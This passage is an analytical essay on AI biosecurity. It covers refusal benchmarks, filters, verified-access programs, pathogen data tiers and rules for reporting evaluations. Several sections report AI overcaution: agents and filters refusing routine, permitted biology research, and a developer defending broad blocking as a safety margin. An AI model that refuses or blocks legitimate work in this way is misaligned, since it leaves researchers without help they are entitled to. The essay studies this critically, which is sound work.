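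Models correctly refused between 5.6 and 96.4 percent of risky prompts. Prompts in the top two tiers counted as risky because the models were serving unverified users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate for these prompts. On average, it answered about 14 of the 398 risky prompts, but it also refused about 34 of the 144 prompts it should have answered.

The second figure includes prompts that were deliberately close to the boundary, so it does not mean that the model refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions. These prompts made up ten of the 24 themes in the permitted set, such as basic or widely known facts about biological weapons, and the strictest models' mistakes clustered in those themes. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 percent of the permitted prompts. Nearly all the serious over-refusal came from Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models.

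Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together in May 2025 but applied its new, stronger safeguards only to Opus 4. On BioTIER, Opus 4 refused just over 90 percent of the risky prompts and Sonnet 4 refused 28 percent. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to the safeguards, though the models differed in other ways too. Newer models from OpenAI and Google also generally refused far more than those companies' older ones, but the older models were tested as they ran in 2026, not as they behaved at release.

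Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' models to refuse questions about concepts as well as requests for practical instructions. In Bostrom's terms, the company was trying to limit idea hazards as well as data hazards. The NSABB's first advice on the H5N1 papers had addressed only data hazards.

One theme accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the risky prompts that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. Marshall and colleagues reported this gap but did not name the theme. They faced the same choice as the editors of the botulinum papers, because naming it would help developers everywhere close the gap but would also tell attackers where to look. SecureBio could still help developers without publishing the name by giving them the benchmark privately, a channel that the botulinum editors had never set up.

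SecureBio tested four of the models again on 2 July, a few weeks after their first test, with the same prompts and the same method of scoring. Three of them had changed a great deal:

| Model | Risky prompts refused, first test | Risky prompts refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

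GPT-5.5 answered about 59 more of the 398 risky prompts in July than before. Google's model improved because the company added a filter outside the model, and it still answered nearly all the permitted prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* cites the Google result as evidence that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions. The result is good evidence for short, direct questions like those in the permitted set, but weaker evidence for long research tasks.

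BioTIER is also limited because it records only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or useful. A model that confidently gives bad advice scores as badly as one that gives expert help. The prompts were single questions with no attempt to get past the safeguards, so a determined user might get more answers than the scores suggest. Newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since replaced many of the models tested.

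### Refusals of ordinary research

BioSecBench-Refusal tests AI agents, which can open files, run programs and work through multi-step tasks. Its 61 "routine" tasks come from published biology. In one, the agent designs molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which might help someone develop an antivenom. The 46 "red-team" tasks describe fictional projects that look innocent but conceal a hazard, which an agent can usually find only by analyzing the attached data. Wintermute and colleagues ran all 107 tasks three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools.

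Depending on the combination, agents refused 7 to 74 percent of attempts at the 61 routine tasks and 1 to 62 percent of attempts at hazardous tasks. Nearly every combination refused legitimate work more often than concealed hazards.

Most refusals came from the developers' filters, before the model had analyzed the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined 4 percent. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones. Wintermute and colleagues concluded that the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the underlying biology.

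The test's design somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while many routine tasks were full of them, so a filter that relied on words was bound to do badly. The result shows that these filters can miss a well-hidden danger, but not that they would miss most real attempts at misuse, some of which might be much less subtle.

Wintermute and colleagues hoped agents would do better if they could reason about the biology. When they asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognized between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the hazards, compared with 13 percent when they only asked the agents to do the work. But GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks also rose, from 4 to 20 percent. In this small sample, asking the model to assess risk seems to have made it more cautious overall, with little sign that it got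 better at distinguishing hazardous tasks from routine ones.

The results of BioSecBench-Refusal differ from those of BioTIER, in which most models answered nearly all the permitted questions, partly because a task with many steps gives a filter many chances to interrupt. The two benchmarks also have different criteria for when a model should refuse. BioTIER's permitted set contains general knowledge and harmless laboratory methods, and its scoring treats refusal as correct for DURC-tier questions from unverified users. Some of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal would probably fall into that tier, so BioSecBench-Refusal might count a response as over-refusal when BioTIER would count it as correct.

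Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, but argue that an AI model that refuses them is stricter than the journals that published similar work. Journals hardly ever reject papers on security grounds, so a model can easily be stricter than they are. A developer could reply that publishing a method once is different from helping every customer use it, since a model can explain the difficult steps and correct mistakes.

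LatchBio, which built a benchmark of model refusals with the company American Wetware, argues that refusals disrupt legitimate work and make biologists trust AI less. Its *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author of the benchmark, as complaining in 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration". Both companies have an interest in fewer refusals, but their complaint is consistent with what Anthropic has admitted about its own filters.

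Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that the over-blocking became a running joke. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts. It said the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests and would let people get many more answers about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork.

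For every 1,000 biology questions the old filter sent to the weaker model, the new one would send about 150. This drop does not show how many of those 150 questions are dangerous, or whether the new filter misses more dangerous questions than the old one did. Anthropic said it had checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content, but its announcement gave no rate for missed cases.

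The company defended its original decision by saying it had judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere, with possibly catastrophic results. It also said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. As a safety margin, its new filter still deliberately blocks some questions that are very likely harmless.

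Anthropic also explained why a precise filter is hard to build. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A request to isolate a venom component could come from a drug developer or a poisoner, and a skilled attacker would try to sound like the drug developer. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, even after the update. Its solution for these users is to verify who they are.

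OpenAI replies that models are getting better at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones. It reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. This claim covers all subjects, however, so a virologist cannot infer from it how often the model will refuse virology questions.

### How a refusal differs from a redacted paper

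Redacting a paper withholds the same information from every reader, while a model that refuses a question may answer it on another attempt. In BioTIER, all 52 models refused ten of the risky prompts at least seven times out of ten, but only four of those prompts every time. A developer also has to decide again what to refuse for each new way of asking, whereas the editors of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* had to withhold only one sequence.

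Refusals are easier to reverse than publication. A company can loosen a filter that proves too strict, as Anthropic did within weeks, or tighten one that proves too weak, as Google did. This gives some support to launching a model with a very broad filter, since it wastes some of users' time, while a missed danger could do far more harm. But tightening a filter does not recall answers people have already received, and it has no effect on open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers without the developer's filter.

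AI companies still decide what their models refuse, although the European Union has imposed obligations on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer can change its rules without explaining why, whereas the NSABB's majority and dissenters both gave their reasons in public during the H5N1 dispute. Three of the four models that SecureBio tested twice had changed substantially within weeks. Developers have commercial reasons both to please paying biologists and to avoid a scandal, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much either influences a filter.

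A model's refusal does little to restrict hazardous information if another model will answer. Marshall and colleagues found that the most permissive model in the BioTIER study answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388, so a user who found one permissive model would gain little from trying others. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the risky prompts.

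SecureBio estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and concludes that even the strictest safeguards offer little practical security if permissive, highly capable models are freely available. In the marginal-value test for the imaginary ferns, such models increase *a*, the share of bad actors who would find the information elsewhere.

This argument is strongest for facts and methods that many models can provide. It is weaker for the abilities that concern Anthropic most, because a model that attempts a difficult task may do it badly, and BioTIER did not test how well models performed. If only one company's model can do the work, attackers cannot get around its refusal by using another model, at least until an unrestricted one catches up. If the gap in biology is also about four months, the refusal delays attackers by roughly that long, which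 is less time than OpenAI took to release the full GPT-2.

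## 2023–2026: Verified access for researchers and limits on biological data

A filter based only on a question's wording can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a poisoner. AI companies have therefore started to check who is asking and to answer some people more freely. In 2012 the US government needed a similar system for the H5N1 papers, but it had no way to give the methods only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. By late 2026 such a system was working for at least one scientific paper, and the leading AI companies were running their own for biologists.

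### A paper with its data in tiers

In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann and others on a Microsoft-led team. The study covered AI-designed toxins and the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. People who write or run that software needed the results, but some of the data and code could also have helped an attacker.

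The team published the article openly and sorted the data and code into tiers by how much harm they might do. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, judges requests for the restricted material. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and sign an agreement before they receive anything. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme. IBBIS can release material that is no longer hazardous, and another organization can take over if IBBIS closes.

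This arrangement answers most of the questions that six current and former NSABB members raised in 2013 about the botulinum sequence, such as who would preserve the data. Stephen Arnon had decided who could check his work, but most of the authors here gave up that power. One of them, Tessa Alexanian, works at IBBIS, so the authors and IBBIS are not fully separate. In 2012, *Science* supported a system of this kind and *Nature* ruled one out.

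But the conditions were much easier than in the H5N1 dispute. The researchers wanted the restriction themselves and could arrange it before publication. No health ministry was waiting for the data to track an outbreak, and the people who most needed it were specialists in a small industry. The case shows that a leading journal can accept restricted access when a channel for it is already in place. It is too early to tell whether the channel will keep the material confidential, since anyone who receives a file can copy it.

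### Checking who is asking

An AI company has an advantage over IBBIS here because the model stays on the company's computers. If a customer turns out to be dishonest, the company can cut off access, though the customer keeps the answers already received.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), Wybitul, a researcher at ETH Zurich, worked out how such a system might operate. Wybitul observed that many questions are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful, because the harm depends on who is asking and why. A model can look for clues in the conversation, but the user may have invented a respectable purpose, whereas an identity document or a certificate from a regulator is harder to fake.

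In Wybitul's scheme, experts would sort sensitive topics into categories by subject and risk, and the company would decide what proof each category required. A classifier would assign each of the model's answers to a category, and the system would check whether the user had the required credentials. Users without them would be refused and told which verification to complete. If the classifier was unsure, the system could allow the answer but log it more closely and review it before the user saw it.

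The chatbot that knows about spotted ferns could tell anyone how to treat a sick plant, but users would have to prove that they worked for a test maker before it would name the strain that inspections miss.

Wybitul suggested that biologists could base the categories on laboratory biosafety levels and the 2012 federal DURC policy. This would borrow directly from existing rules, but those rules classify whole organisms and experiments, whereas a chatbot supplies small pieces of knowledge. Experts would therefore have to break each dangerous activity into its parts and judge how often each part serves a harmless purpose. Wybitul admitted that some parts might be indispensable to both harmless and harmful work.

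An ordinary identity check costs less than $2 per person and only has to happen once. It mainly deters misuse and leaves a record for investigators. For riskier categories, Wybitul proposed relying on certificates that governments already issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

Wybitul also estimated, from Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models, that even a badly designed system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. The burden would be uneven, since most users would never notice the checks but a virologist might face them all day.

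Wybitul's strongest argument is that a company makes nobody worse off if it asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, because users who dislike the check can accept the refusal. This holds only if the company does not start refusing more requests because verified access exists.

### What the companies offer

One of OpenAI's programs for life scientists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI's models give these institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block help with weapons and other acute risks. Verified institutions therefore get access to a middle category of answers, like the DURC tier in BioTIER.

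In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life science research, as a preview for selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request access* requires the organization to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, control which of its staff use the model, and put one person in charge of safety. The applicant must also pass a government ID check.

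Another program covers OpenAI's mainline models. The September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organization's behalf, and to describe a research purpose that fits the organization's mission. Approved applicants may use the models only for the activities in their application, which can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

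OpenAI leaves much of the supervision to the customer institution, which needs a way to report misconduct, controls against insiders who might abuse their access, and a named person to monitor staff use of the program. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorized access. The 2014 federal DURC policy divided the work similarly, with universities reviewing their own scientists and reporting to the funding agency. There is no evidence that OpenAI copied the policy, and both arrangements may simply reflect how hard it is to supervise a laboratory from outside.

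Anthropic's program took longer to open. In August 2026, while Fable still blocked professional biology queries, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company was working with the US government on access to its Mythos models and had enrolled the first participants. By late November, life scientists could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

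Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards. On one benchmark of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The stricter safeguards therefore reduced performance only slightly across science as a whole, though the benchmark gives little idea of how much they would hinder a virologist.

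Both companies monitor the users they have admitted. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, which could worry a drug company with trade secrets. Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and answers that stay on the customer's own systems.

Customers who think a company has treated them unfairly have less recourse. OpenAI's terms let it suspend access without a refund "in its sole discretion", and that clause provides no right of appeal. OpenAI can also change the terms by posting new ones. Wybitul's proposal has no appeals process either. A scientist who loses access in the middle of a project can ask the company to reconsider but can't appeal to an independent body.

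### Keeping pathogen data out of models

None of these programs can restrict a model that anyone can download, so some researchers have proposed controlling the data that developers use to train biological models. An international group of more than 100 researchers endorsed such controls in 2025 at a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a detailed proposal. One co-author was Jaspreet Pannu, whose list of AI capabilities of concern had drawn on the May 2024 federal policy. Thomas Inglesby and Michael Imperiale, both prominent in the H5N1 dispute, commented on the paper.

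The proposal depends on the claim that a model trained without data on dangerous viruses will be worse at tasks involving them. Two models provide some evidence for this. ESM3, which generates proteins, performed noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2 is a language model trained on DNA instead of words. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. The model was poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function.

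Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This strengthens the case that the missing data had caused the weakness. It also shows that leaving data out of an open model's training gives limited protection if others can obtain that data and train the model on it.

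These experiments measured how well models predict properties of viruses, not whether a model could design a dangerous virus that worked or how much it would help a person who wanted to make one. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the evidence as early. They also acknowledge that several models can already use genetic sequences to predict how well viruses will function, without the laboratory measurements that their proposal restricts most tightly. If models can learn enough from sequences, the group would have to revise its tiers.

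### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The proposal sorts data on pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two sets of numbers do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition for access | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
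| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Records of use, download limits, alerts for unusual behavior |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that might cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of the particular use | Work only inside a secure system, decoy data that reveals intruders |
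| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, fuller records of where data came from |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their program to the place that holds the data, where it would run, and staff would check the results before releasing them. A fern researcher could learn how many strains an inspection test misses without seeing the strains' names. English researchers already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. If someone trained a model on the most hazardous data, the model's weights would have to stay in that environment too.

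Health researchers have used such systems successfully, but not to train large AI models, which would take far more computing power. Some of the other tools are also unfinished. Bloomfield and colleagues say that hidden marks in genetic data are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and that decoy data could mislead honest scientists. They think it may be impossible to durably hide sensitive data from the people analyzing it.

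The group designed its plan for running the system to avoid the failings of earlier American policy. It criticizes the DURC rules for asking scientists what they could "reasonably anticipate", for leaving oversight to the agency that funds the research, and for exempting companies that take no federal money. Under its plan, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules for every scientist, whoever paid for the work. The lead scientist would classify a project's data before collecting it, a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body.

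The insistence on deadlines and appeals comes from NIH's experience with human genetic data. NIH committees can take months to decide who may use the data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary and were nearly impossible to challenge.

The proposal still has some of the problems it criticizes. Its definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, and the scientist in charge would again make the first assessment. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the new board to replace the general definitions with precise ones that name virus families and quantities of data. Those would be easier to apply but, like the earlier lists of agents, could miss unforeseen dangers.

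The restrictions would not apply to a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing is then too valuable to limit. In principle, this exemption avoids the worst problem of 2012. But H5N1 would have been a hard case, because it had infected only about 600 people in 15 years yet still concerned health officials in several countries.

### Who gets shut out

Rich institutions can most easily meet the conditions for access. A large drug company has security staff and someone who handles insider threats, while a small university laboratory may have neither. Certificates for handling dangerous pathogens also differ between countries, and some scientists cannot get one. A country that sends virus samples abroad might reasonably object if its own scientists could not use the resulting models or data. Officials feared this kind of resentment during the H5N1 dispute.

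In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. The government was worried about software vulnerabilities rather than biology, but the effect was similar to that of the export controls on the H5N1 papers. When the government relented, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations.

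Supporters of verified access have offered partial remedies. Wybitul wanted companies to approve people manually where no suitable certificate exists, and Bloomfield's group wanted Congress to fund a shared research environment that small laboratories could use. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that advanced AI should give defenders an advantage over attackers. The company has created a program for vetted developers and government partners. OpenAI pays their access costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

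In August 2026 Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted places to scientists around the world, but the biologists among them still could not use its best models for professional work. A laboratory in a poor country therefore needs both funding and someone to vouch for it.

### Private gatekeepers and dishonest researchers

AI companies also have conflicts of interest when they decide which biologists may use the best tools. They have products to sell and reputations to protect, and some of the scientists they judge may work for competitors or criticize their safety claims. As a nonprofit, IBBIS has less of a commercial interest, but it is not fully independent, because one of its staff co-wrote the paper whose data it guards.

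The companies can reply that they are responsible for their models and can act quickly when they find misuse. Government control is not clearly better, because NIH's committees decided slowly and the June 2026 order came suddenly. An independent appeals body would answer much of the objection while leaving the first decision with the company. Bloomfield's group proposed one for data, and companies could create one for their models without waiting for a law.

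Verification also cannot reveal what someone intends. Physical keys and ID checks make it harder for a criminal to forge a credential or steal an account, but an insider with genuine credentials is harder to stop. The government's suspect in the anthrax letters was a working microbiologist who could probably have passed an identity check and given a convincing account of his research.

That is a good reason for the additional controls. OpenAI still blocks help with weapons for approved institutions, and its insider controls guard against dishonest employees. Logs may lead investigators to someone after an attack, and may deter people who fear being caught. They also link named scientists to their questions, and someone could leak that information or use it for surveillance. Wybitul recommended analyzing the logs in ways that protect privacy, but any logs useful to investigators will still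 reveal something about users to the company.

### Models that anyone can download

A person who runs an open-weight model at home faces no identity check, so verified access, like refusals, matters most while open models are less capable than closed ones.

Bloomfield's group argues that data controls could reduce this problem. Computing power and code are widely available, but new measurements of how viruses behave are expensive and take expertise to produce. If neither the developers of open models nor the people who later modified them could get the most sensitive data, releasing the weights would be safer, so restricting a small part of the data would benefit open science.

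The argument is plausible for specialized models like Evo 2, but the rules would leave large gaps. They would cover only newly created data, so anything already in public databases would remain available. They would do little about chatbots, which learn much of their biology from papers and textbooks. A scientist in a country without the rules could also publish the kind of data that an American laboratory had to restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts a similar one.

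## 2023–2026: Withholding details of AI evaluations

The data controls that Bloomfield's group proposed would keep some knowledge out of models. A dangerous capability evaluation measures how much of that knowledge a model has anyway, but publishing the evaluation can spread the knowledge. Suppose the developer of the chatbot with knowledge of spotted ferns wants to find out whether it would help vandals. Its staff ask the chatbot which strain the garden centers' inspection misses and grade the reply against the right answer. If the developer publishes the question and answer, vandals can learn the strain's name without using the chatbot. If it publishes only a score of 20 percent, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot has little of this knowledge or the test was badly designed.

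Evaluators also have a reason to hide test questions that is unrelated to attackers. If a test appears online, later models may learn the answers in training, which makes their scores much less meaningful. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, calls this "contamination" and recommends keeping a large share of any test set private. BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal both restrict access to their test sets.

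### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Leading AI developers used their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to discuss what to publish. In March 2025 the Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorted the details of a biological evaluation into three tiers. Items it marked with an asterisk may belong in a different tier if the results are sensitive.

| Tier | Who should see it | Contents |
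|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question; scientific field; outline of methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' background; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; model enhancements\* |
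| 3 | The developer and others directly responsible for managing the risk | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; training data; private datasets |

For the first tier, the Forum wants a report to describe the kind of test and, if it was a benchmark (a fixed set of questions), to give one example with any hazardous detail, such as the name of a virus, removed. The report should state how much biology the participants knew, how people scored on the same test, and how risky the company judged the model before and after adding safeguards. It should normally name the models, but not draw attention to one that is both unusually helpful to attackers and poorly protected. If the analysis reveals an exploitable weakness, the company should fix it before publishing the finding.

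The second tier includes threat models, which describe who might attack and how. The Forum would keep the most serious ones mostly private even within trusted networks. The tier also includes the detailed methods of uplift studies and the details of model enhancements, which are the extra tools, training and prompting that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Many experts wanted companies to publish the details of enhancements, but the Forum found too little agreement to put them in the first tier.

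In the third tier, a company may disclose a model's weakness more widely once it has fixed the problem or after a set time, such as 12 months. Training data stays private because of the risk of misuse, attention hazards and what the Forum calls "proprietary concerns". Private test sets go only to developers, evaluators and security officials who need them for a decision.

According to the Forum, some experts want more openness in every category when a company claims that its model cannot do something dangerous. The results give an attacker little if the model lacks the ability, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. But if a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than an overall risk level.

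This reasoning works less well for the test than for the model's answers, because the correct answer to the fern question names the strain whether or not the chatbot knew it. The approach also gives the public the least information about the most capable models, whose safety depends on safeguards that outsiders have the most reason to check.

The tiers resemble the NSABB's 2007 options, which included leaving out details, delaying publication until an agreed endpoint and sending the full text to a limited group. But the Forum does not cite the board in its text or footnotes, so no borrowing is documented. Their defaults are also nearly opposite, since the board wanted restrictions to be rare, while the Forum would share information more widely only with "high confidence" that this will not create an information or attention hazard. Taken literally, that rule would forbid much of the first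 tier, because even announcing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons draws some attention to that possibility.

### A checklist for model reports

The Forum's tiers cover what a company may publish, but not how much information a reader needs. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Most of them worked at research and testing organizations, including SecureBio, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

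STREAM has 28 criteria. A model report should state, for example, how many questions the test had, who wrote and graded the answers, which safeguards were on, how testers elicited the model's best performance, and how human experts scored. It should also state how long the company's staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting only its minimum. A high total does not mean the model is safe or the test was good, because a company can earn full marks by describing a bad test honestly.

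One criterion, "falsification", is whether the company stated in advance what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For example, a company might decide before testing that a score below 60 percent on an easy test would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill, and that a higher score would call for more testing. Without such a statement, the company could see the score first and then explain why it was reassuring, whatever it was.

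McCaslin and colleagues suggest two ways of handling sensitive content. The first is a redacted example, in which a company publishes at least one question and answer with the dangerous words blacked out. The company also states how long the missing passages are and how hard the question is compared with the others. In the fern example, it could print the question about the inspection, black out the strain in the answer, and add that about half the other questions were harder. Readers would then know what kind of knowledge the test measured.

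The second is attestation, in which the company gives the omitted details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that party's statement about them in the model report. The standard does not deduct points for omissions handled this way. Readers must then trust the independent party instead of the company, which is an improvement only if that party has the time and skill to check the details and does not depend on the company's goodwill.

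STREAM calls for more openness about elicitation than the Forum's tiers do. It asks companies to publish their methods in detail and to use attestation only for the sensitive parts. This matters because a company that tests its model halfheartedly will get a low score, and a reader who sees only the score will think the model is weak.

### What the 2025 reports left out

Three members of the STREAM team applied the standard to reports that companies had written before it existed (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and sent the companies draft assessments for comment.

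They combined alternative criteria, which left 23 to check. Sixteen of these were at least partly met by at least one test in at least one report, and eight of the 16 were fully met. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-described test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude, and five of 19 for Gemini.

No report met the other seven criteria. The most important gaps were example questions, full details of elicitation, and the conditions that would have falsified the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues offered possible reasons for each. Companies may have feared that publishing an example question would reveal something dangerous or contaminate later training. Elicitation methods might help attackers or be commercially valuable. Some companies prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which makes it harder to say in advance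 what would change their minds.

Other omissions had no obvious connection with security. OpenAI's o3 report gave o3 and an older model, o1, the same score of 59 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting, so readers could have concluded that o3 was no better. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio later used its recommended version, in which a model must find every correct choice, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. SecureBio had not yet published that recommendation when OpenAI wrote its report, but a sentence on how the format might affect the scores would have warned readers without helping an attacker.

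Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

Reed and colleagues thought that model reports were becoming more detailed over time. The evidence for 2026 is less systematic but suggests that outside testing has improved more than companies' explanations of their own decisions. SecureBio disclosed that it had tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the biological filters off, which is the kind of detail about versions and safeguards that STREAM requires. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, praised OpenAI's external testing in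 its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) but urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Mowshowitz raised the same gap in November by asking what result would have changed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2. This is the falsification criterion that none of the 2025 reports met.

### RAND adapts the definition of DURC

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) is a procedure for judging which parts of a report are dangerous, written for the biosecurity center at RAND, a research organization that also works on AI. Atanda and colleagues created the category "information hazard of concern". They describe its definition as synonymous with that of DURC in the May 2024 federal policy, but they apply it to any biosecurity project, including work on AI, without a list of agents.

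The lead researcher answers ten questions with the project proposal and 16 more within eight weeks of starting, and answers all 26 again at the end. The second set includes estimates of how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, on scales from 1 to 5. A grid converts the two averages into one of four recommendations:

- publish the results;
- publish them without the hazardous methods or data;
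- share them only with selected people who need to know;
- do not do the research.

A project with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2, for example, falls into the second group.

Rappert had criticized the NSABB's 2007 framework for not explaining how to compare harms. The grid provides a method, but it can give very different risks the same score. Atanda and colleagues warn that the lowest likelihood score covers both a 0.01 percent chance and a 1 percent chance. If a leak would ruin ten million ferns, the expected loss would be 1,000 ferns at the lower probability and 100,000 at the higher one. Atanda and colleagues therefore recommend extra care with unlikely but catastrophic outcomes.

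As under the federal rules, the lead researcher makes the first assessment. The center's leaders review it and can consult an advisory board of internal and outside experts, but the center makes every decision itself.

### Two studies of novices

Two uplift studies from February 2026 show what researchers can publish about a dangerous ability, and why the details matter. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people without biological training do computer-based biology work. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, each under one of the two conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The people with AI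 could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

AI raised novices' accuracy across eight sets of tasks from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

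The one clear exception was a long virology task, on which novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without it. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, which may have left the AI less to add, and had accidentally omitted part of the instructions. The study had other weaknesses. Only ten people did all the written questions, everyone knew whether they were using AI, and a few participants found some of the test questions online.

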